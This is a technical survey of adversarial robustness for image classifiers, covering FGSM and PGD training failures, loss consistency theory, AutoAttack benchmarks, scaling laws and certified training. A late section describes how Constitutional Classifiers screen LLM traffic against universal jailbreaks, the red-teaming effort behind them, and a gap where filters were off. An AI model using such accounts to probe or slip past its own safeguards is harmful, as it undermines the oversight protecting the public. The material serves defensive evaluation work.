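The search that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full length, x′ = x + r · sign ∇ₓ Loss. It finds the worst perturbation whenever the loss is linear inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues reported that at larger radii, networks trained with FGSM resisted FGSM attacks but had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers noticed that this failure happens suddenly, partway through a training run that had seemed normal, and named it catastrophic overfitting.

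Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting as it happened. Within one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to the one-step attack. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack dropped from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step perturbation and a PGD perturbation, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The one-step search had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

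The loss had become misleading near the data, a condition known as gradient masking. A weak test can miss this. For example, measured accuracy under a three-step attack was 86% after the collapse. Images where the right class had the smallest lead over the others tended to lose their robustness first, and a second training run showed a similar order.

Training does not undo the damage because the slope of the training loss gives gradient descent almost no push back toward robust weights. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in the run, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%.

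*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the collapse as overfitting to a trigger. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data that the network learns to associate with a label. The FGSM perturbation can play the same role because FGSM uses the true label to compute it, so it carries information about that label. This account of what the network learns from the perturbed images is compatible with Pan's explanation of why the loss does not stop the network from learning it.

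Most remedies change the perturbation. *SORA* (2026) lists several, including random starts, larger random noise and step sizes that adapt to each image. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A random start raised the average to 43.1% but was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Noise from a range wider than r gave 47.8% with a deviation of 0.4 points, and training took no longer. The figure for plain FGSM probably overstates how well the method works, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which would normally come from before the collapse.

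Pan's own remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under a ten-step attack drops by more than a set threshold. The loss also includes two terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the resets, but none of four did with them. AutoAttack accuracy with the resets was 50.5%, level with the best multi-step result in Pan and Yao's comparison. The resets did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Because Pan made the detailed measurements on plain FGSM training, this failure weakens the link between the diagnosis and the remedy.

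### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training fails more gradually. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The search still finds harmful perturbations, unlike in a catastrophic collapse, but the robustness the network learns in the balls around its training images does not carry over to new images. The exact solvers have the same weakness in an extreme form, since they can reach zero adversarial risk on a randomly labeled sample.

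The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack on held-out images. Xu and colleagues apply it to every method they compare, using 1,024 held-out images and a 20-step attack. Another remedy is a running average of the weights. In Pan and Yao's comparison, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%, while adding about 1% to training time. That gain in robustness is larger than the differences between most competing training losses, so a comparison is unreliable if only one method uses averaging.

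Softer labels can also help. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain, even on a perturbed image that is close to another class. Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that such hard labels often cause robust overfitting. They also cite a method that replaces these labels with probabilities derived from the network's own predictions. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the weights before each update, in a direction that increases the loss, so that training favours networks that still perform well when their weights change slightly. AWP scored 53.9% in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, 0.7 points more than PGD training.

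### How an update moves the boundary

A weight update raises the score of the true class at the perturbed image. If the search pushed the image across the decision boundary, the update tends to move the boundary outwards past the perturbed image. But the network uses the same parameters for all images, so the boundary also moves elsewhere, possibly towards other images.

Xu and colleagues worked out the speed of this motion. For an image x, let m be the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so that m = 0 on the boundary, and let x̂ be the boundary point closest to x. The distance from x to x̂ is the margin of x, and it changes at the rate

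speed = (rate at which training changes m at x̂) / ‖∇ₓ m(x̂)‖.

If an update raises m at x̂ by a small amount, the boundary there moves outward by that amount divided by the slope of m. The same increase in m therefore moves the boundary further where the slope is smaller. For maximum-norm attacks, the slope is the sum of the absolute slopes of m with respect to each pixel. When the boundary's speed is positive, x is becoming more robust.

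The researchers computed how fast the decision boundary moved during one PGD training update on two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch that the update was meant to protect. The measurement covers only one update per network, so it does not establish that the boundary keeps moving closer to the same images throughout training. It does explain how the average loss can fall while some images become easier to attack.

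### Attempts to steer it

Several methods try to choose which parts of the decision boundary move. MMA training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each image its own radius. To increase the average margin, it finds the boundary point closest to each correctly labelled image and lowers the loss there, which pushes the boundary away from the image. But the average can grow because images already far from the boundary end up even farther from it, and Xu and colleagues found that MMA was less robust than PGD training at every radius they tested.

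Another approach is to penalize curvature. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe how a trained network's decision boundary near an image is sharply curved in some slices through the input space and flat in others. In slices along random directions, the boundary is usually far from the image. If the loss has nearly the same gradient throughout a ball, it is close to linear there, and even a one-step search finds nearly the worst perturbation. GradAlign therefore penalizes differences in direction between the gradients at neighbouring points. In Pan and Yao's comparison, it brought single-step training to an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.0%, but training took 5,612 seconds, almost as long as PGD training. Larger noise achieved practically the same accuracy in about a third of the time.

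ELLE, a penalty with a similar aim that takes less compute, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at 3% would produce these figures. Yet average accuracy under a ten-step attack was 50.7%, with a deviation of only 3.5 points. Apparently one network had learned to defeat the ten-step attack without being robust, and selecting checkpoints by that attack did not reveal the problem.

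Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, deliberately chose weaker attacks. A full PGD search can carry an image far across the decision boundary into a region of images from the other class, so training has to fit conflicting labels there. When they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, a 20-step search heavily mixed the classes in the network's inner layers. Their friendly adversarial training looks for the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by some minimum amount. In practice, it runs PGD and stops τ steps after the predicted label first changes. Setting τ = 0 stops the search at that change, while setting τ to K, the maximum number of steps, gives ordinary PGD training.

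As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to change a label, so the attacks grow stronger automatically. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than with PGD training, competitive robust accuracy and less computation, since many searches end early. They also prove an upper bound on adversarial risk that is tighter than the bound behind TRADES, though a tighter bound does not guarantee that training will find a better classifier. The bound holds because any misclassified image has a surrogate loss of at least 1, so a mild adversarial example is enough to count the error.

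A later method, GAIRAT (2021), tried to protect vulnerable images by giving more weight to those whose predicted label changed after few PGD steps, using the number of steps as a measure of margin. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 15 points below that of PGD training. The number of steps is a poor measure of distance because it also depends on how well the gradients guide the search.

Xu and colleagues made the margin itself the object of training. Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a cost

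h(R) = (1/α)·exp(−αR) if the margin R is below r₀, and 0 otherwise.

Here α sets how strongly training prioritises small margins. The loss falls as the margin grows, and its slope is steepest at small margins, so moving the boundary away from the most vulnerable images reduces the loss fastest. The speed formula gives the gradient, and training raises m at the closest boundary point with a weight of exp(−αR)/‖∇ₓ m‖. Finding the exact closest point takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so DyART replaces the highest competing score with a smooth upper estimate. The resulting boundary is slightly closer to the image than the true one, so pushing it outwards increases a lower bound on the margin.

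The table shows results on CIFAR-10 from Xu and colleagues, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, r = 8/255 | Robust, r = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.7% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

DyART improved robust accuracy by 1.5 points over PGD training at the usual radius and kept nearly all the clean accuracy. On the network without prior robustness, it also reduced the share of the most vulnerable images whose margins shrank in one update, from 29.2% to 15.3%. It is unclear how much of this comes from giving priority to small margins. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the factor exp(−αR) only falls from 1 to 0.83 as the margin R grows from 0 to r₀, so the cut-off at r₀ and the division by the slope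 may matter more.

None of these methods has replaced the older ones. In 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues still chose PGD training, TRADES and MART as representative methods to build on. MART also combines clean and perturbed images. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to DyART. It draws several perturbed images at random, favouring harmful ones, and gives those with the highest loss less weight in the update. This suits its goal of resisting most perturbations rather than the worst one, but a network that meets this goal can still be vulnerable to a real attack.

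### Which surrogate losses lead to the optimal classifier

Even if the search were perfect and the network could represent any function, minimizing the loss might not produce an optimal robust classifier. Statisticians call a loss adversarially consistent if every sequence of score functions that drives the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk to Lᵣ. As the stripes example showed, the logistic loss can fail this test.

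Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, traced the failure to points where both labels are equally likely. At such a point, a score s has an average loss of

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s).

If φ is convex, this average is never below φ(0), so a score of zero is optimal. That is harmless without an adversary, because either label is equally good, but dangerous with one, because scores near zero can be positive at one point and negative at a nearby one. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already found the same conflict in linear models. Where the label is uncertain, convex losses favour scores near the boundary, which a robust classifier should avoid.

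Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, show that changing the sign of the score at a single point can raise the adversarial risk as much as the stripes do. In their example, both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the adversary can move any point to any other. The score is 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the worst-case loss tends to its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at 1.

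They then proved that this is the only obstacle. Under mild conditions on φ, a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0).

At a point where both classes are equally likely, the average loss must therefore be higher for a score of zero than for some other score. The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It equals 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ and stays there, so its average at such a point is 1 for a score of zero and ½ for a score of ρ. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eˢ) narrowly fails, because its average is ½ at every score. Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(s−τ)) with τ > 0 raises the average for a zero score above ½ and makes the loss consistent, as Meunier and colleagues had conjectured.

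*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) seemed to rule this out by stating that, without assumptions on the distribution, no continuous loss is consistent under attack. Meunier and colleagues objected that the paper counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary. At a single point with both labels equally likely, a score of zero minimises the loss but has a classification risk of 1 instead of ½. Frank and Niles-Weed's positive theorem depends on assigning the zero score to one of the classes.

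A loss that fails for some distributions may still work for others. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proved the uniqueness criterion introduced with the stripes example. Suppose the two classes are equally common Gaussians on a line with the same variance. If r is less than half the distance between the means, the optimal classifier is essentially unique and convex losses work. At larger radii, always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 are both optimal, and convex losses can fail. If the Gaussians instead have the same mean but different variances, the optimal classifier is essentially unique at every radius.

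Meunier and colleagues showed that convex losses that are consistent in ordinary training are also safe if some classifier has zero adversarial risk. Many image problems may meet this condition, since Bhagoji and colleagues found that the samples of two CIFAR-10 classes were separable at radii well above 8/255. Inconsistency is therefore probably not the main reason why trained networks still fail at 8/255. In general the question is open. Frank cites a distribution with a unique Bayes classifier whose optimal robust classifier is not unique at any positive radius. There is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

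These theorems allow every score function, but training searches a restricted class. For such classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, worst-case convex and sigmoid losses give no useful bound on adversarial risk, while the ρ-margin loss gives one for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. But the ρ-margin loss is hard to minimize because it is flat at negative scores, so an image that the adversary has pushed across the boundary contributes no gradient. At the start of training, that would be nearly every image. Cross-entropy, the usual extension of the logistic loss to many classes, gives its strongest gradients on those images.

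### What convergence proofs cover

For linear classifiers, the search has the exact solution given earlier, a shift of the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Training therefore minimizes the average of

φ( y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖₁ ).

If φ is convex and decreasing, this surrogate loss is convex in w and b, and gradient methods with suitable step sizes approach its lowest value. When some hyperplane separates all the balls with a positive margin, scaling up its weights drives the logistic loss towards zero. Once the average loss on n points is below (ln 2)/n, every point's loss is below ln 2, so no attack within the radius succeeds on the training sample. If no hyperplane separates the balls, training still minimizes the surrogate loss, but the solution may not have the fewest errors under attack.

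The known proofs for neural networks require extremely wide layers. Their parameters barely move from their random starting values during training, and the network's output is almost a linear function of these changes, so much of the analysis for the convex case applies again. Gao, Cai and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of such networks reaches a surrogate loss close to the best robust loss. However, they measure the trained network's loss under the attack used in training, so their theorem does not rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.

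This gap matters because any search gives only a lower bound on the true inner maximum. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) notes that a continuous version of the PGD search stops wherever the gradient vanishes, including at saddle points, from which the loss still rises in some directions. The paper adds a push along the direction of greatest upward curvature to get the search moving again. Mądry and colleagues found evidence in favour of ordinary PGD when they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

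The same experiment cannot show whether the search succeeds on a network trained in another way, because training shapes the loss that the search climbs. When single-step training collapses, the training loss stays low because the search fails, even though the decision boundary is close to almost every image. A low loss under PGD could in principle have the same cause, and ruling this out requires an upper bound on the inner maximum.

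## What adversarial training achieves in practice

Without an upper bound on the inner maximum, researchers judge a trained network by attacking it as hard as they can, because a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. They count an image as robust only if every attack they try on it fails.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

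- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of the PGD search that adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class. Its loss divides the true class's lead by the spread of the highest scores, so it still gives useful gradients when a network's scores are so large that those of cross-entropy vanish.
- FAB, which looks for the closest point on the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it can succeed where gradients mislead the other three.

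AutoAttack has fixed settings, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published defences and in all but one case measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by over 10 points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed radius per data set.

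The measured robustness of even a well-trained network depends on the attack used. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, but *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind it, reports 78.21% under a 50-step PGD attack. An attack's strength can also depend on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that Auto-PGD was close to the best available attack in its original code but far weaker in another widely used library.

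AutoAttack itself can overestimate robustness to Euclidean attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built a rival set of attacks that could use up to 12,000 forward and backward passes on each image, and tested it on 13 networks that they had not used to design it. Under Euclidean attacks, the new set lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and for one network the figure fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under maximum-norm attacks, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

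The maximum-norm figures on the leaderboard are therefore probably close to the truth, but the agreement does not prove this. The rival set of attacks relies on gradients throughout and includes a modified Auto-PGD, so it could miss some of the same adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

### The record and its cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare the networks' clean accuracy with that of earlier robust networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead compares the clean accuracy of all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with that of ordinarily trained networks. One of the rankings uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, the gaps are averages in percentage points, and the last column gives clean and robust accuracy.

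| Data and radius | Networks | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same architecture | Most robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

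The gap to the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have newer architectures. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, but exact matches exist for only 90 of the 186 networks. For most of the others, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related architecture. Including those networks changes the average gaps to 7.6, 3.5, 17.5 and 8.5 points.

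The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because Bunzel assumes that an ordinary network related to the most robust CIFAR-100 network would reach 95.34%, which is the same architecture's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10. Comparisons of exactly matched networks may understate the loss of accuracy, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra training data.

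The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average for robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the accuracy of the best ordinary network rose from 87.5% to 91.0%.

The newest networks in Bunzel's data date from 2024. Wang (2026) reports higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 76.4% with 91.9% clean accuracy. Wang replaced the last layer of an existing robust network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. This raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8.

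The result is not comparable with the leaderboard because Wang used a different set of attacks, under which the unmodified network scores 74.1% instead of its official 73.71%. The new layer also computes its typical examples partly from the other images in the batch. The label the network gives an image can therefore change with those other images, and an adversary who controls them gains another way to attack. The leaderboard record remains 75.28%.

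### How robustness grows with scale

The record network is a modified version of one from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve the CIFAR-10 problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated up to 100 million synthetic ones with each of several image generators. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, using ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, and completed more than 200 training runs in total.

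They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E′ remains however large both become. The quality of the synthetic images affects the last two terms. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it by F, the Fréchet inception distance, which is 0 when the synthetic images have the same statistics as real ones. Their corrections amount to

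B′ = B(1 + F)^s and E′ = E(1 + F)^t,

where s and t are two more fitted constants. For a generator with F = 1.76, the floor E′ is 0.56, and for perfect synthetic images it would be 0.48.

The fit also implies that ten times as much computation is best used to train a network about 3.0 times as large on 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same computation reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more. The largest run used 500 million images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71% with 93.68% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* later added about 1.6 points by changing the trained network's activation functions so that they suppress small deviations of features from their average.

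Further scaling improves robustness little. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also measure at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

These numbers are extrapolations: reaching the target would take almost a billion times the computation of the largest run, and the plateau depends on a floor that no experiment came near. A second formula, which fits the low-quality data better, puts the floor for perfect data at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The researchers also had to convert predicted losses into accuracies. They measured accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. The forecast of slow progress is more reliable than the predicted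 height of the plateau.

The forecast also assumes that the training recipe and type of network stay the same. A better method could need far less computation, and the gain from *MeanSparse* came without a larger training run.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images have changed class. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images as input, labelled the attacked versions. The three people also labelled the originals, and were about 25 percentage points more accurate on these than on the attacked versions.

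If people would label all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, hence the estimate that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label. In a stricter count, the researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like, say, a bird. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

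The human figure of 90% matches the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but it comes from three people who knew the project and from attacks on a single network. Because the attacks targeted that network rather than the people, a search for images that confuse humans might find more invalid images. Attacks on a less robust network might produce fewer invalid images, because they can succeed with changes that look like noise to a person.

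These images also limit what can be concluded from the exact bounds for finite samples, which were zero for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes well beyond 8/255. Those bounds compare only the images in the sample. An attacked image of a horse may look like a bird to most people even if it is far from every bird image in the sample. A classifier that agrees with people will be counted as wrong on that image, while one that detects traces invisible to people could in principle still answer "horse".

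### Later evidence on scaling

Two later studies are relevant to the forecast, but neither repeats the CIFAR-10 calculation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from almost 50% for small networks to below 15% for the largest. However, the attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions rather than a search for the worst change within a radius. The fitted line also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

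*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate against spam classifiers below 10%. The classifiers were based on Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same amount of text. When the model doubled in size, the computation needed for adversarial training grew by a factor of about 1.5, while the computation used for the original training doubled. Adversarial training therefore took up a smaller share of the total in larger models.

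The spam result is more encouraging than the image results, but they aren't directly comparable because the studies measure different things. The spam study measures performance against a fixed target under one attack of limited strength, whereas the image study measures how close accuracy under a strong set of attacks can get to human accuracy. The forecast of a plateau near 90% is therefore still based on the evidence from 2024.

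### Attacks that differ from those used in training

Training against one kind of perturbation gives uneven protection against others. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks under several norms, including the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an adversary with an L1 radius of 12 can switch twelve values from one extreme to the other. An adversary with a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values, but none by more than about 0.03. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images for six of the networks.

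| Perturbations in training | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Maximum norm (ResNet-18) | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Euclidean (ResNet-18) | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three norms | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Up to 120 changed pixels | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research group. The one trained with Euclidean perturbations scores 13 points lower than the other under maximum-norm attacks but 39 points higher under L1 attacks. The first network in the table ranks first of the 20 under maximum-norm attacks across all radii, but twelve large changes are enough to defeat it on most images.

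The Gaussian example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones suggests a reason. The best classifier against a maximum-norm adversary in that example relied on the strong coordinate alone. An L1 adversary with radius 1 can concentrate its whole perturbation on that coordinate and raise the error rate to 50%. The Bayes classifier spreads its weight over all the coordinates, and its error rate against the same adversary is only 24%. Protecting a classifier against small changes to many coordinates can therefore make it more vulnerable to large changes in a few.

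*S2O* (2026) measures protection against several norms at once with union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so it is at most 7.8% for the first network and 36.0% for the one trained on all three norms. The most robust network under one norm may be a poor choice for someone who does not know which attack to expect. Talluri cites an earlier benchmark of 16 networks and nine types of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below that of random guessing.

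Transfer is sometimes better than this. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues tested two networks trained with maximum-norm perturbations, which had nearly the same accuracy under that norm, 45.3% and 46.1%. Under L1 attacks with radius 40, one had an accuracy of 8.1% and the other 36.1%. The training norm alone therefore does not determine how well robustness transfers, and a leaderboard based only on the maximum norm would rate these two networks as almost equal.

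Rankings also depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. They therefore recommend comparing whole curves of robust accuracy against radius.

The strength of the training attack also matters. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, classifiers trained against random word changes never reached the 10% target under a stronger, gradient-guided attack, whatever their size.

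### Screening the traffic of a language model

Outside image recognition, the AI company Anthropic has deployed Constitutional Classifiers with its Claude models. The classifiers read conversations between users and the model and block help with dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic text, including generated attacks, based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat the safeguards on many different questions.

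An attacker may write anything here, so no perturbation radius applies and testers cannot report robust accuracy in the usual sense. Instead, they measure how much effort a successful attack takes and how useful the resulting answers are. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), graders compare an answer with a list of expected topics and count it as a success only if it covers enough of them.

In the first large test, 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype. NeuronFeed reports that none found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, an updated version raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Participants in a later public contest with rewards found one universal jailbreak.

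The next version needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system that uses one fortieth as much as a simpler design that checks every exchange in full. Most of the saving comes from a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system refused 0.05% of real queries. This rate covers all queries, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of harmless queries.

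Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that none found a universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The consultancy OwnYourAI reproduces a comparison in which the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was 0.005, against 0.019 for the previous generation. If these are rates per thousand attempts, the newer figure represents one discovery. Chance alone could then produce a rate between almost zero and 0.028, so the improvement in robustness is much less certain than the reduction in compute.

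Human testers, like a weak attack on an image classifier, can miss weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with public contests held between April and September 2026. The automated system did better in 23 of 24 tests and found its results within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Hours of human testing without a successful jailbreak are therefore a weaker guarantee than they seem, though Anthropic can use what the automated attacks find to improve the classifiers.

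Classifiers also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The company disclosed the gap in a risk report and downgraded its earlier assessment.

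## Training networks whose robustness can be proved

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no perturbation within radius r changes the network's label for a given input. Adversarially trained networks rarely allow such proofs. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3%, but a verification program given up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

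Certified training produces networks for which proofs are easier to find. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the ball, whereas certified training minimizes an upper bound. Let mᵢ be the score of the true class minus the score of another class i, and let m̲ᵢ be a number that mᵢ provably cannot fall below anywhere in the ball. For the cross-entropy loss,

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ)).

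If every m̲ᵢ is positive, the network gives the right label throughout the ball.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute m̲ᵢ is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a training method. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval guaranteed to contain it. If the intervals for a layer's inputs have centres c and half-widths d, the intervals for its outputs before the ReLU have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|d, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network.

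Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.4) and r = 0.2 in the maximum norm. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the true class leads the other class by m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. Without an attack, m = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The inputs lie in the intervals x₁ ∈ [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ ∈ [0.2, 0.6].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [−0.2, 0.6].
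3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and h₂ in [0, 0.6].
4. The lowest possible lead is therefore 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the highest is 1.4 − 0 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The lower end is negative, so IBP cannot certify the label, although the true lowest lead is 0.2 and the label is safe. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.8. An interval records the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together, and this loss of information builds up from layer to layer. In this example IBP gives a lowest lead of 0.6 − 4r, but the true value is 0.6 − 2r. IBP can therefore certify the label only up to r = 0.15, half the true limit of 0.3.

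Linear bounds keep track of the dependence on the input. When t is between −0.2 and 0.6, max(0, t) is never above the line 0.75t + 0.15. Using this line in place of h₂ gives m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.1 throughout the ball, so the proof succeeds. CROWN is a widely used method of this type.

### Why loose bounds can train better

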